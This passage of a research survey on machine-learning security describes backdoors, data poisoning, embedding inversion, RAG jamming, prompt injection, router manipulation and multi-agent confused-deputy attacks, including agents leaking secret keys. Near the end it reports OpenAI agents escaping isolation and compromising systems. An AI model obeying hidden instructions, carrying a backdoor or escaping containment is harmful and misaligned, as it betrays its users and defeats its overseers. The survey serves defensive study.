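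These results are compatible because Sun and colleagues let honest participants hold correct examples of the digits under attack, while Wang and colleagues picked cases that almost nobody else's data could correct. Size limits therefore protect common inputs well but rare ones poorly. The risk also depends on the number of participants. Sun and colleagues note that a realistic phone system might have ten million, so an attacker would have to compromise 50,000 phones to control 0.5% of them. One dishonest member is a much greater threat in a consortium of 20 hospitals.

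Wang and colleagues also proved that, under mild conditions, a model that is vulnerable to adversarial examples can be given a backdoor. A complete defence against backdoors would therefore have to eliminate adversarial examples first. They also showed that finding backdoors is computationally intractable in the worst case, though this does not rule out detectors that work on typical models.

Stricter defences can also exclude honest participants with unusual data, because their updates look much like an attacker's. Krum, a rule that picks the update closest to the others, never chose an update from any of the ten honest participants who had correctly labelled Southwest planes.

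*Salvaging Federated Learning by Local Adaptation* (2020) reports that two defences, differential privacy and averaging rules that resist attackers, can make the joint model less accurate for many participants than a model they train alone, which removes their main reason for taking part. Under local adaptation, each participant adjusts the finished joint model to their own data, for example by training it a little further. This improves accuracy for individual participants, so the server has a better chance of keeping its defences without losing participants.

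### Untrusted training code

Someone who writes the training code can plant hidden behaviour in a model without joining the training or seeing the data. Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov (2017), in *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much*, considered a company that trains a model on private records with someone else's code. The company runs the code in a sealed environment with no network connection, checks the model's accuracy and then releases the model or lets the public query it. The code's author can therefore get the records out only by having the code store them in the model.

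That was easy because a neural network has spare capacity. If the attacker will later have white-box access, the code can store training data in the model's parameters, for instance in digits too small to affect its answers. One text classifier leaked 70% of its 10,000 training documents this way with no loss of accuracy.

If the attacker will have only black-box access, the malicious code instead adds meaningless inputs to the training set, with labels that encode the private data. The model memorizes these labels, and the attacker later recovers them by submitting the same inputs. A classifier that outputs only "male" or "female" reveals one bit per query, yet the researchers reconstructed 17 complete faces from one such model. Checks for overfitting would not have caught this, since the model performed normally on the company's own training and test data.

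This result limits what a secure training service can guarantee. Hunt, Song and colleagues (2018) built Chiron, a service that hides the customer's data from the operator, and the operator's algorithm and model structure from the customer. It relies partly on SGX, an Intel processor feature that isolates a program from the rest of the machine. Chiron protects the data during training, but Song and colleagues' earlier attack worked even in an environment they assumed was equally well isolated. Isolation controls where the code can send data, but it does not by itself control what the code stores in a model that the customer later opens to the public.

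Malicious code can also plant a backdoor in a model trained on clean data. During training, a program computes the loss, a number that measures the model's errors, and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, altered only the code that computes the loss, so that it also counted errors on a hidden task. They called the attack blind because the attacker sees neither the data nor the finished model. The code creates its own triggered examples and automatically balances the hidden task against the main one.

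| Assigned task | Trigger | Hidden behaviour | Accuracy on assigned task, clean → backdoored | Accuracy on hidden task, clean → backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise objects | One pixel | Answer "hen" | 69.1% → 68.9% | 0% → 99% |
| Read two-digit numbers | Pixel pattern | Add or multiply the digits | 95.8% → 96.0% | 1% → 95% |
| Count faces | One pixel | Identify four particular people | 87.3% → 86.9% | 4% → 62% |
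| Judge film reviews | The name "Ed Wood" | Answer "positive" | 91.4% → 91.3% | 53% → 98% |

The face counter is the most worrying case because a system installed to count the people in a room can also identify them, whereas an adversarial patch could make a classifier label an image "hen" without any backdoor. The face counter identifies people with a modest 62% accuracy, and the malicious code would need to know who appears in the training photographs, for example from their metadata. The film-review backdoor needs no tampering with inputs, since anyone who mentions the director triggers it.

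A careful reviewer could find the backdoor in the source code, but the researchers found that the tests in popular libraries checked only the shape of the loss, not whether its value was correct. Learning a hidden task requires extra operations, so they proposed that an expert approve and sign a record of the operations that training should perform. The program would then compare every training step with that record. This defence works only if the attacker cannot alter the record or change the model in some other way.

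### Poisoned training data

An attacker who can only contribute training data has less control but many more opportunities. In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) studied tools that suggest the next piece of code as a programmer types. Developers train these tools on thousands of public code repositories, whose owners can put anything in them. The attacker wanted the tool to recommend insecure choices, such as ECB, an encryption mode that reveals patterns because it turns identical blocks of text into identical blocks of ciphertext.

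The researchers added poisoned files to the training data of a completion tool based on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. ECB went from never being the top suggestion for an encryption mode to always being it. An obsolete, insecure version of a web-security protocol rose from 2.2% to 90.5%, and a dangerously weak setting for password-based encryption rose from 0.6% to 77.4%. The tool's general accuracy did not fall. Pythia, a different design that Microsoft had deployed, was harder to poison. After the attack, the obsolete protocol was its top suggestion 39.5% of the time, and ECB almost never was.

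Schuster and colleagues also tried to target one project by tying the bad advice to text typical of that project's files. When they only poisoned the training data, ECB became the top suggestion in 49.5% of targeted files but also in 22.0% of others. When they altered the trained model directly, the figures were 73.6% and 0.3%. Such a narrow attack is harder to discover because most users never see the bad suggestion.

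Defences performed badly. Two methods for finding poisoned files wrongly flagged at least 41% of the legitimate ones in the GPT-2 tests, even though the researchers had given them samples of the attacker's own files. Removing little-used parts of the network and retraining it on clean data suppressed most of the bad suggestions, but reduced accuracy by up to 2.3 percentage points for GPT-2 and 6.9 for Pythia. The researchers did not measure how often programmers would accept the suggestions.

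These attacks used at least 800 poisoned files for each insecure choice. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that the success of their own poisoning attack depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. They trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. But gibberish is easy to teach, and the experiment did not show whether so few documents could make a large model write insecure code.

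Engineers who can't vet every document may still want to know how much poisoned data their training process can tolerate. In *Mithridates*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2023) proposed measuring this by the resistance point, the smallest percentage of poisoned training data at which the model suddenly starts to learn a backdoor.

The engineer doesn't know which backdoor an attacker will choose, so Mithridates tests one that is deliberately easy to learn, with a trigger covering 5% to 10% of each input. A real attacker would gain nothing from such a large trigger, because an adversarial example of that size works without poisoning. Smaller or more complicated triggers should take more poisoned data to learn, so the test gives a cautious estimate of how much an attacker would need.

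Before the final training run, developers already try many settings, such as different learning rates, and keep the most accurate combination. Mithridates raises the resistance point by searching for settings that score well on both accuracy and resistance. This increased resistance to several kinds of backdoor three- to fivefold, with a small loss of accuracy. An attack that previously required 1,000 poisoned examples would now require 3,000 to 5,000. Developers can also set quotas so that no single contributor supplies that many.

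Mithridates requires few resources. This matters because few companies will rebuild their training systems against a hypothetical threat, and in 2023 Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov knew of no public case of a backdoor attack on a model in production. Mithridates does not help against malicious code, though, and the 2025 result complicates its use of percentages. If a fixed number of documents is enough to plant a backdoor, regardless of dataset size, a resistance point measured on a small dataset may greatly overstate the protection of a larger one.

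### Altered models

Many developers start from a model published by someone else, who controlled everything about its training. In *Spinning Language Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021) showed that such a model can slant what it writes without making obvious mistakes. For example, it might summarize news articles normally but produce a favourable summary whenever an article mentions a certain politician.

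Unlike a stop sign, which has one correct label, an article has many acceptable summaries, some more flattering than others. An attacker can therefore train a summarizer to slant its summaries without the plainly wrong answers that the backdoors described above give. During training, the attacker uses a second model to score the tone of each summary and rewards the summarizer for both accuracy and the desired tone. The attacker doesn't have to write any slanted examples, so the method works even for a new politician or product that nobody has written about yet.

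The researchers called this threat "propaganda-as-a-service". A propagandist could order a model with a chosen trigger and slant, then either post its summaries on social media or publish the model for unsuspecting news sites to build on. In tests, the slant carried over to models derived from the altered one or trained on its output.

On BBC articles containing the trigger word, the share of summaries rated positive rose from 41.2% to 65.3%, while a standard score for word overlap with human-written summaries fell only from 41.7 to 40.2. On a larger collection from 38 news publishers, the positive share rose by just 2.5 percentage points. The ratings came from the same tone-scoring model that the attacker used in training, so the increases may partly reflect the summarizer learning what that model rates as positive. Some of the output was also crude. One summary described an escaped lion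 as "badass", and a text generator kept repeating "fantastic". The experiments show that the attack is possible, but they don't show that its output would persuade readers.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also proposed a test that needs only black-box access and checks whether a model treats any name on a list differently from the others. The test can find a trigger only if the defender has guessed it and included it on the list.

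Altered models have since become more dangerous because programs now act on the models' output. *Backdooring Open-Weight AI Models* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a security company's test of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and edit. People often download versions that others have modified to remove the model's refusals, usually without checking what else has changed. The company planted a backdoor in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and then in one with 7 billion, at almost no cost. It connected the larger model to Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, where the model answered normal requests properly but sent out the project's passwords and keys when the trigger appeared. Because the company planted the backdoor itself, the test doesn't show how common such models are. It shows that a small altered model, which in 2021 could slant a summary, can now steal credentials when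 connected to an agent with access to them.

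## Stored embeddings and hostile content in deployed systems

Even an unaltered model can expose data or act against its user once a company connects it to private documents and to material written by strangers. Many such systems rely on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts, images or sounds so that similar items lie close together. A company can use a model called an encoder to compute an embedding for each document, then store the embeddings in a vector database. A search finds the stored embeddings closest to that of the query. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model then writes an answer from the retrieved documents. Closeness usually means cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings treated as arrows, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

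Some companies keep their documents in-house and send only the embeddings to an outside database service. This protects the documents only if nobody can recover the text from the embeddings.

### Recovering text from embeddings

*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), which Shmatikov co-authored with Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, showed that an attacker who has a stolen embedding and can query the encoder that produced it can often recover the original text. One network guesses the text from the embedding. The attacker embeds the guess, and a second network uses the difference between the two embeddings to correct the wording. The attacker repeats the correction until the embeddings nearly match. Different texts rarely share an embedding, so a perfect match almost certainly means the attacker has found the original.

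The first guess was almost never exactly right. With 50 rounds of correction and several candidate texts kept at each round, the researchers exactly recovered 92% of 32-token passages similar to those used to train the attack (a token is a word or part of a word). With an OpenAI encoder, they recovered 61% of passages of about 32 tokens but only 8% of those averaging 81 tokens. In short extracts from hospital notes, with invented names in place of the real ones, they recovered 89% of full names and 26% of whole extracts.

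Adding a little random noise to each embedding cut a standard word-overlap score to 13% of its original value and made searches only about 2% worse. Morris and colleagues suggested adding noise only as a defence against naive attacks. An attacker who trained on noisy embeddings might do better.

The same method also works against a newer commercial encoder, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) used at most five rounds of correction and recovered 47.4% of short health-related prompts and 24.5% of general ones, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces. The prompts were 60 to 80 characters long, and many health questions share stock phrases, so the higher figure is weak evidence of how well the method would recover medical records. In 2024 Morris and others extended the idea to language model inversion, which Elaasar and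 Lopes describe as reconstructing a prompt from the probabilities a language model gives to possible next tokens.

### Translating embeddings from an unknown encoder

These attacks require access to the encoder. Jha, Zhang, Shmatikov and colleagues (2025) showed in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* that keeping the encoder private may not protect a company's embeddings. Two encoders place the same text at completely different points, so one encoder's numbers are meaningless in the other's space, but an attacker can translate between the two spaces.

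Their method, vec2vec, relies on the distances between texts. If two encoders capture meaning, texts that are close together in one space should be close together in the other. The spaces are like two maps of the same country drawn at different angles and without place names. The attacker needs a large collection of embeddings from the unknown encoder, another encoder they can query freely, and a rough idea of the hidden documents, such as knowing that they are in English. They do not need any text embedded by both encoders.

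Vec2vec converts embeddings from either encoder into a shared space and from there into the other encoder's space. Let *F*₁ be the translation from the unknown space to the known one, and *F*₂ the translation back. Three conditions do most of the work in training:

- A second network, which learns to tell translated embeddings from genuine ones, should be unable to do so.
- A round trip should end where it began. Training therefore penalizes the average of ‖*F*₂(*F*₁(*x*)) − *x*‖², a condition known as cycle consistency.
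- Any two embeddings should be about as similar after translation as before it.

The first condition alone would allow translations that look genuine but belong to the wrong texts. In one test, removing either of the other two conditions reduced matching accuracy from 91% to zero.

The researchers trained vec2vec on Wikipedia answers and search queries, then tested every pairing of five encoders in both directions. They measured accuracy by translating each embedding and checking whether the nearest candidate in the known space came from the same text.

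| Encoders | Wikipedia answers and queries (8,192 candidates) | Tweets (800 candidates) | Medical records (8,192 candidates) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on the same kind of base model (6 translations) | 99–100% | 91–100% | 46–100% |
| Built on different base models (14 translations) | 82–100% | 53–100% | 1–60% |

The second row is the more meaningful test because encoders with the same kind of base model were already highly compatible. On the Wikipedia material, comparing their embeddings without any translation gave the right match at least 99% of the time. With different base models, the same comparison was right almost 0% of the time, so vec2vec's near-perfect matching on familiar text is a strong result. Its accuracy on medical records depends heavily on the pair of encoders, and the perfect scores there came only from two encoders that were already similar.

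An attacker can learn about the documents without a perfect match. For each medical record, the researchers picked the ten disease descriptions, out of 2,673, whose embeddings were closest to the translated one. Depending on the base models, at least one of the ten was correct for 9% to 36% of records, compared with 3% to 20% without translation. They also tried to reconstruct 50 emails from the energy company Enron. For the best pairs of encoders, GPT-4o judged that the reconstructions revealed some information about 80% of the emails, including names, dates, financial details and lunch orders. This is a much looser standard than recovering the text. For example, one reconstruction showed that an email was about an expense report but garbled the rest.

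The attack also needs many leaked embeddings. In one test, vec2vec matched 92% of texts with 1 million embeddings from the unknown encoder, 81% with 50,000 and only 1% with 10,000. Training was unstable, so the researchers ran it several times and kept the best result.

*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) removed much of vec2vec's computation and instability. It groups each collection of embeddings into clusters, matches the clusters by how similar they are to one another, and fits essentially a rotation from one space to the other. This takes under ten minutes on an ordinary processor, while vec2vec takes one to seven days on a graphics processor. With about 26,000 embeddings from each encoder, it matched 96% to 100% of texts. Dar tested only the Wikipedia material and did not try to extract information, so the results on medical records may be no better than before.

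Keeping the encoder secret is thus weak protection for a large database of ordinary text. A company should guard its embeddings as carefully as the original documents. Disguising the embeddings is unlikely to help, because search works only if the embeddings of similar texts stay close together, and vec2vec exploits that closeness. In the conference talk *The Emperor's New Embeddings*, Fitzsimons (2026) argues more broadly against products that scramble a model's inputs while keeping them useful for predictions.

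### Forged similarity

An attacker can also alter an item to give it an embedding of the attacker's choice. Shmatikov worked on several forerunners of this attack. In 2018 he and Song made small changes to images of printed text that caused optical character recognition (OCR) software to output different words. In 2020 he and other colleagues poisoned the text from which word embeddings are learned, changing which words had similar embeddings. He also worked that year on semantic collisions, which are unrelated texts that a language model rates as similar. Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* that the attacker could not freely choose both texts in a collision.

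Their own attack on encoders that put images, sounds and text in one space lets the attacker choose any target. The attacker takes an image *x* and a target *y*, such as an unrelated phrase, and looks for a small change δ that maximizes the cosine similarity between the embeddings of *x* + δ and *y*. The changed image looks much the same to a person, but any program that relies on the embedding treats it as if it showed the target, even if the attacker doesn't know the program exists.

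Requiring a closer match does not help, because real images and their captions are only loosely aligned and a forged pair can be closer than any genuine one. With white-box access to the encoders, the attack fooled classifiers more than 99% of the time. The researchers also used illusions made with public encoders to help attack Amazon's Titan, a commercial encoder they could only query, and succeeded on 42% of test images. Compressing images can remove small changes, but versions of the attack designed to survive compression succeeded 88% and 94% of the time.

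An attacker can gain more from targeting a search engine, since one item can appear in response to thousands of queries. Some items in an embedding space, called hubs, happen to be close to many unrelated ones and turn up in too many searches. Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) made hubs deliberately in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*. They averaged the embeddings of 100 sample queries and altered an image until its embedding was close to that average. In a collection of 5,000 images, one altered image became the top result for more than 21,000 of 25,000 queries, compared with 102 for the most common natural hub.

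This attacker knew the encoder and took the sample queries from the same set as the test queries, so the figure is close to a best case for the attacker. But many companies use public encoders. An attacker can also aim a hub at one subject, such as cars. Existing methods for suppressing natural hubs did not stop these narrower hubs, probably because they look more like popular results than universal hubs do.

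### Hostile documents, images and queries

The content of a retrieved document can also affect what the language model writes. *Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) describes an attacker who wants a RAG system to decline to answer a particular question. For example, a restaurant owner might want to keep bad reviews out of an AI-written summary. A refusal is less suspicious than a false answer because models often decline to answer and a refusal contains nothing to fact-check.

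The attacker can add and edit one document and can query the system, but does not know which encoder or language model the system uses. The document includes the expected question, so the search nearly always returns it. An automated procedure changes the rest of the document one token at a time and keeps the changes that move the system's reply towards a refusal. With six open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, one document blocked answers to between 28% and 73% of the questions the system had previously answered.

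Documents made for one of these models blocked at most 19% of questions on another. The researchers also made documents specifically for three commercial models and blocked one to three questions out of ten, but the test was too small to establish a rate. Models with higher scores on a safety benchmark tended to be more vulnerable, probably because such benchmarks reward caution, which the attack exploits. Operators should therefore test separately whether a stranger's document can stop their system from answering.

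The attacker can instead use indirect prompt injection, which means hiding an explicit instruction in a document that the model reads while working for someone else. This blocked up to 90% of questions in some tests, but it works only if the model follows instructions in the documents it retrieves. The automated procedure doesn't need the model to follow instructions in documents, so training models to ignore them may not stop it.

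Images can carry hidden instructions too. The slanted summarizer that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov built in 2021 required an altered model. *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows how an attacker can get a similar effect from an unmodified model by making small changes to a picture. The model still answers the user's questions about it, but with a slant, an advertisement or a link that the attacker chose. Shmatikov and his co-authors call the hidden content a meta-instruction because it controls how the model answers rather than forcing a fixed reply.

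They tested 15 images on three open models. The share of answers with a Republican slant rose from zero to between 18% and 45%, and the share containing an advertisement rose from zero to between 33% and 51%. Other aims were harder to achieve, with one model's share of negative answers rising only from 3% to 5% and another's falling. Images made for an open model worked poorly on OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose share of positive answers fell from 28% to 23% with images meant to raise it. The attack clearly works on models that the attacker can examine, but these results give little reason to expect it to work on commercial ones.

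In another attack, the hostile content comes from the user. Many companies save money with a router, a program that sends easy queries to a cheap language model and hard ones to an expensive one. *Rerouting LLM Routers* (2025), which Shmatikov co-authored, describes short strings of text that a user can add to any query to control which model receives it. The strings worked on several open-source and commercial routers without making the answers worse. A user could get the expensive model for every query at the operator's cost. The paper proposes "control plane integrity" as a security requirement: a hostile user should not be able to influence the routing.

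In a later study by other researchers, *RerouteGuard* (2026), three kinds of attack on four routers succeeded more than 80% of the time on average. The added text often made a query look more complex than it was. A filter trained to recognise this detected almost all the attacks and wrongly flagged fewer than 4% of normal queries.

### Confused deputies

The consequences are more serious when a system can act. In a multi-agent system, one language model, the orchestrator, divides a task among others that might browse the web, read files or run code. In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (2025), Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov showed that an attacker can use a hostile web page to take control of the whole system.

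Their attack is a case of the confused deputy problem, which the computer scientist Norm Hardy described in 1988. In this problem, someone tricks a program with legitimate powers, the deputy, into using powers that they themselves lack on their behalf. In a multi-agent system, the agent that reads a web page may not be able to run code, but it reports to an orchestrator that can ask another agent to do so. Agents exchange results, status reports and error messages, which the orchestrator uses to decide what to do next. If hostile content gets into these messages, the orchestrator treats it as information from a trusted agent.

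The researchers tested three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, with few changes to their default settings. A hostile web page led the frameworks to run unsafe code 45% to 64% of the time, averaged across models. With some combinations of model and orchestrator, it worked every time. Earlier kinds of indirect prompt injection almost never did. Running the system in an isolated container protects the rest of the computer, but not the emails, passwords or files that the agents need.

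Triedman and colleagues do not attribute the attack's success to missing safety training in the individual agents, because it sometimes worked even after an agent had refused to take part. In one test, an agent refused to write harmful code, another wrote it with a warning not to run it, and a third ran it. Each agent saw only part of what was happening, and none checked whether the user had authorized the action. Refusals by single agents are therefore not enough to prevent the attack, but better models might still help, since an orchestrator that questioned unexpected reports would presumably be harder to fool.

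### Restricting the system or strengthening the model

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia, several universities and other organizations, makes the broader recommendation to treat the model as an untrusted component, as an operating system treats the programs it runs. A separate program called a reference monitor would check every action against a security policy before it takes place. The policy would follow least privilege, which Shmatikov had once wanted to apply to what models learn, and would track where sensitive information goes.

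One of the paper's eleven cases concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Instructions hidden in a code file led it to read secret keys and send them out through a network command that it could run without human approval. A rule against sending those keys to unknown addresses would have blocked the leak no matter why the model attempted it. The main advantage of system-level defences is that, when correctly enforced, they do not depend on the model's judgement. Attackers have repeatedly found ways around defences that rely on a model recognising hostile instructions.

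Writing the rules is difficult, however. A phone app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs. An agent gets a new task in ordinary language each time, and the permissions it needs may change as it works. Tracking information is also hard because a language model mixes everything it reads. The paper presents both as open research problems.

Shmatikov's results also support making the models themselves more robust. A reference monitor can stop an agent from sending out a password, but it cannot stop a system from declining to answer a question or giving a slanted description of a picture, because neither is a forbidden action. The encoder and the language model have to resist this kind of harm. The position paper acknowledges that robust models reduce the burden on other defences and argues only against relying on them alone. For agents that can run code or spend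 money, enforced limits should come first, because a single failure can do serious damage.

The same limits matter when the agent itself is the danger. The position paper cites an incident in which OpenAI's agents, running in internal tests with reduced safeguards, escaped their isolation and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In October 2026, after several such disclosures, 420 scientists signed *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community*, including Eugene Bagdasarian, Shmatikov's frequent co-author.

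The letter calls for better alignment, to make models behave more predictably, and for stronger containment. It asks organizations to start by disconnecting models with hacking abilities from the internet, and it proposes an international body to set standards and record containment failures. Shmatikov's papers on embeddings and agents address the narrower danger of an outsider turning a working system against its owner or user.
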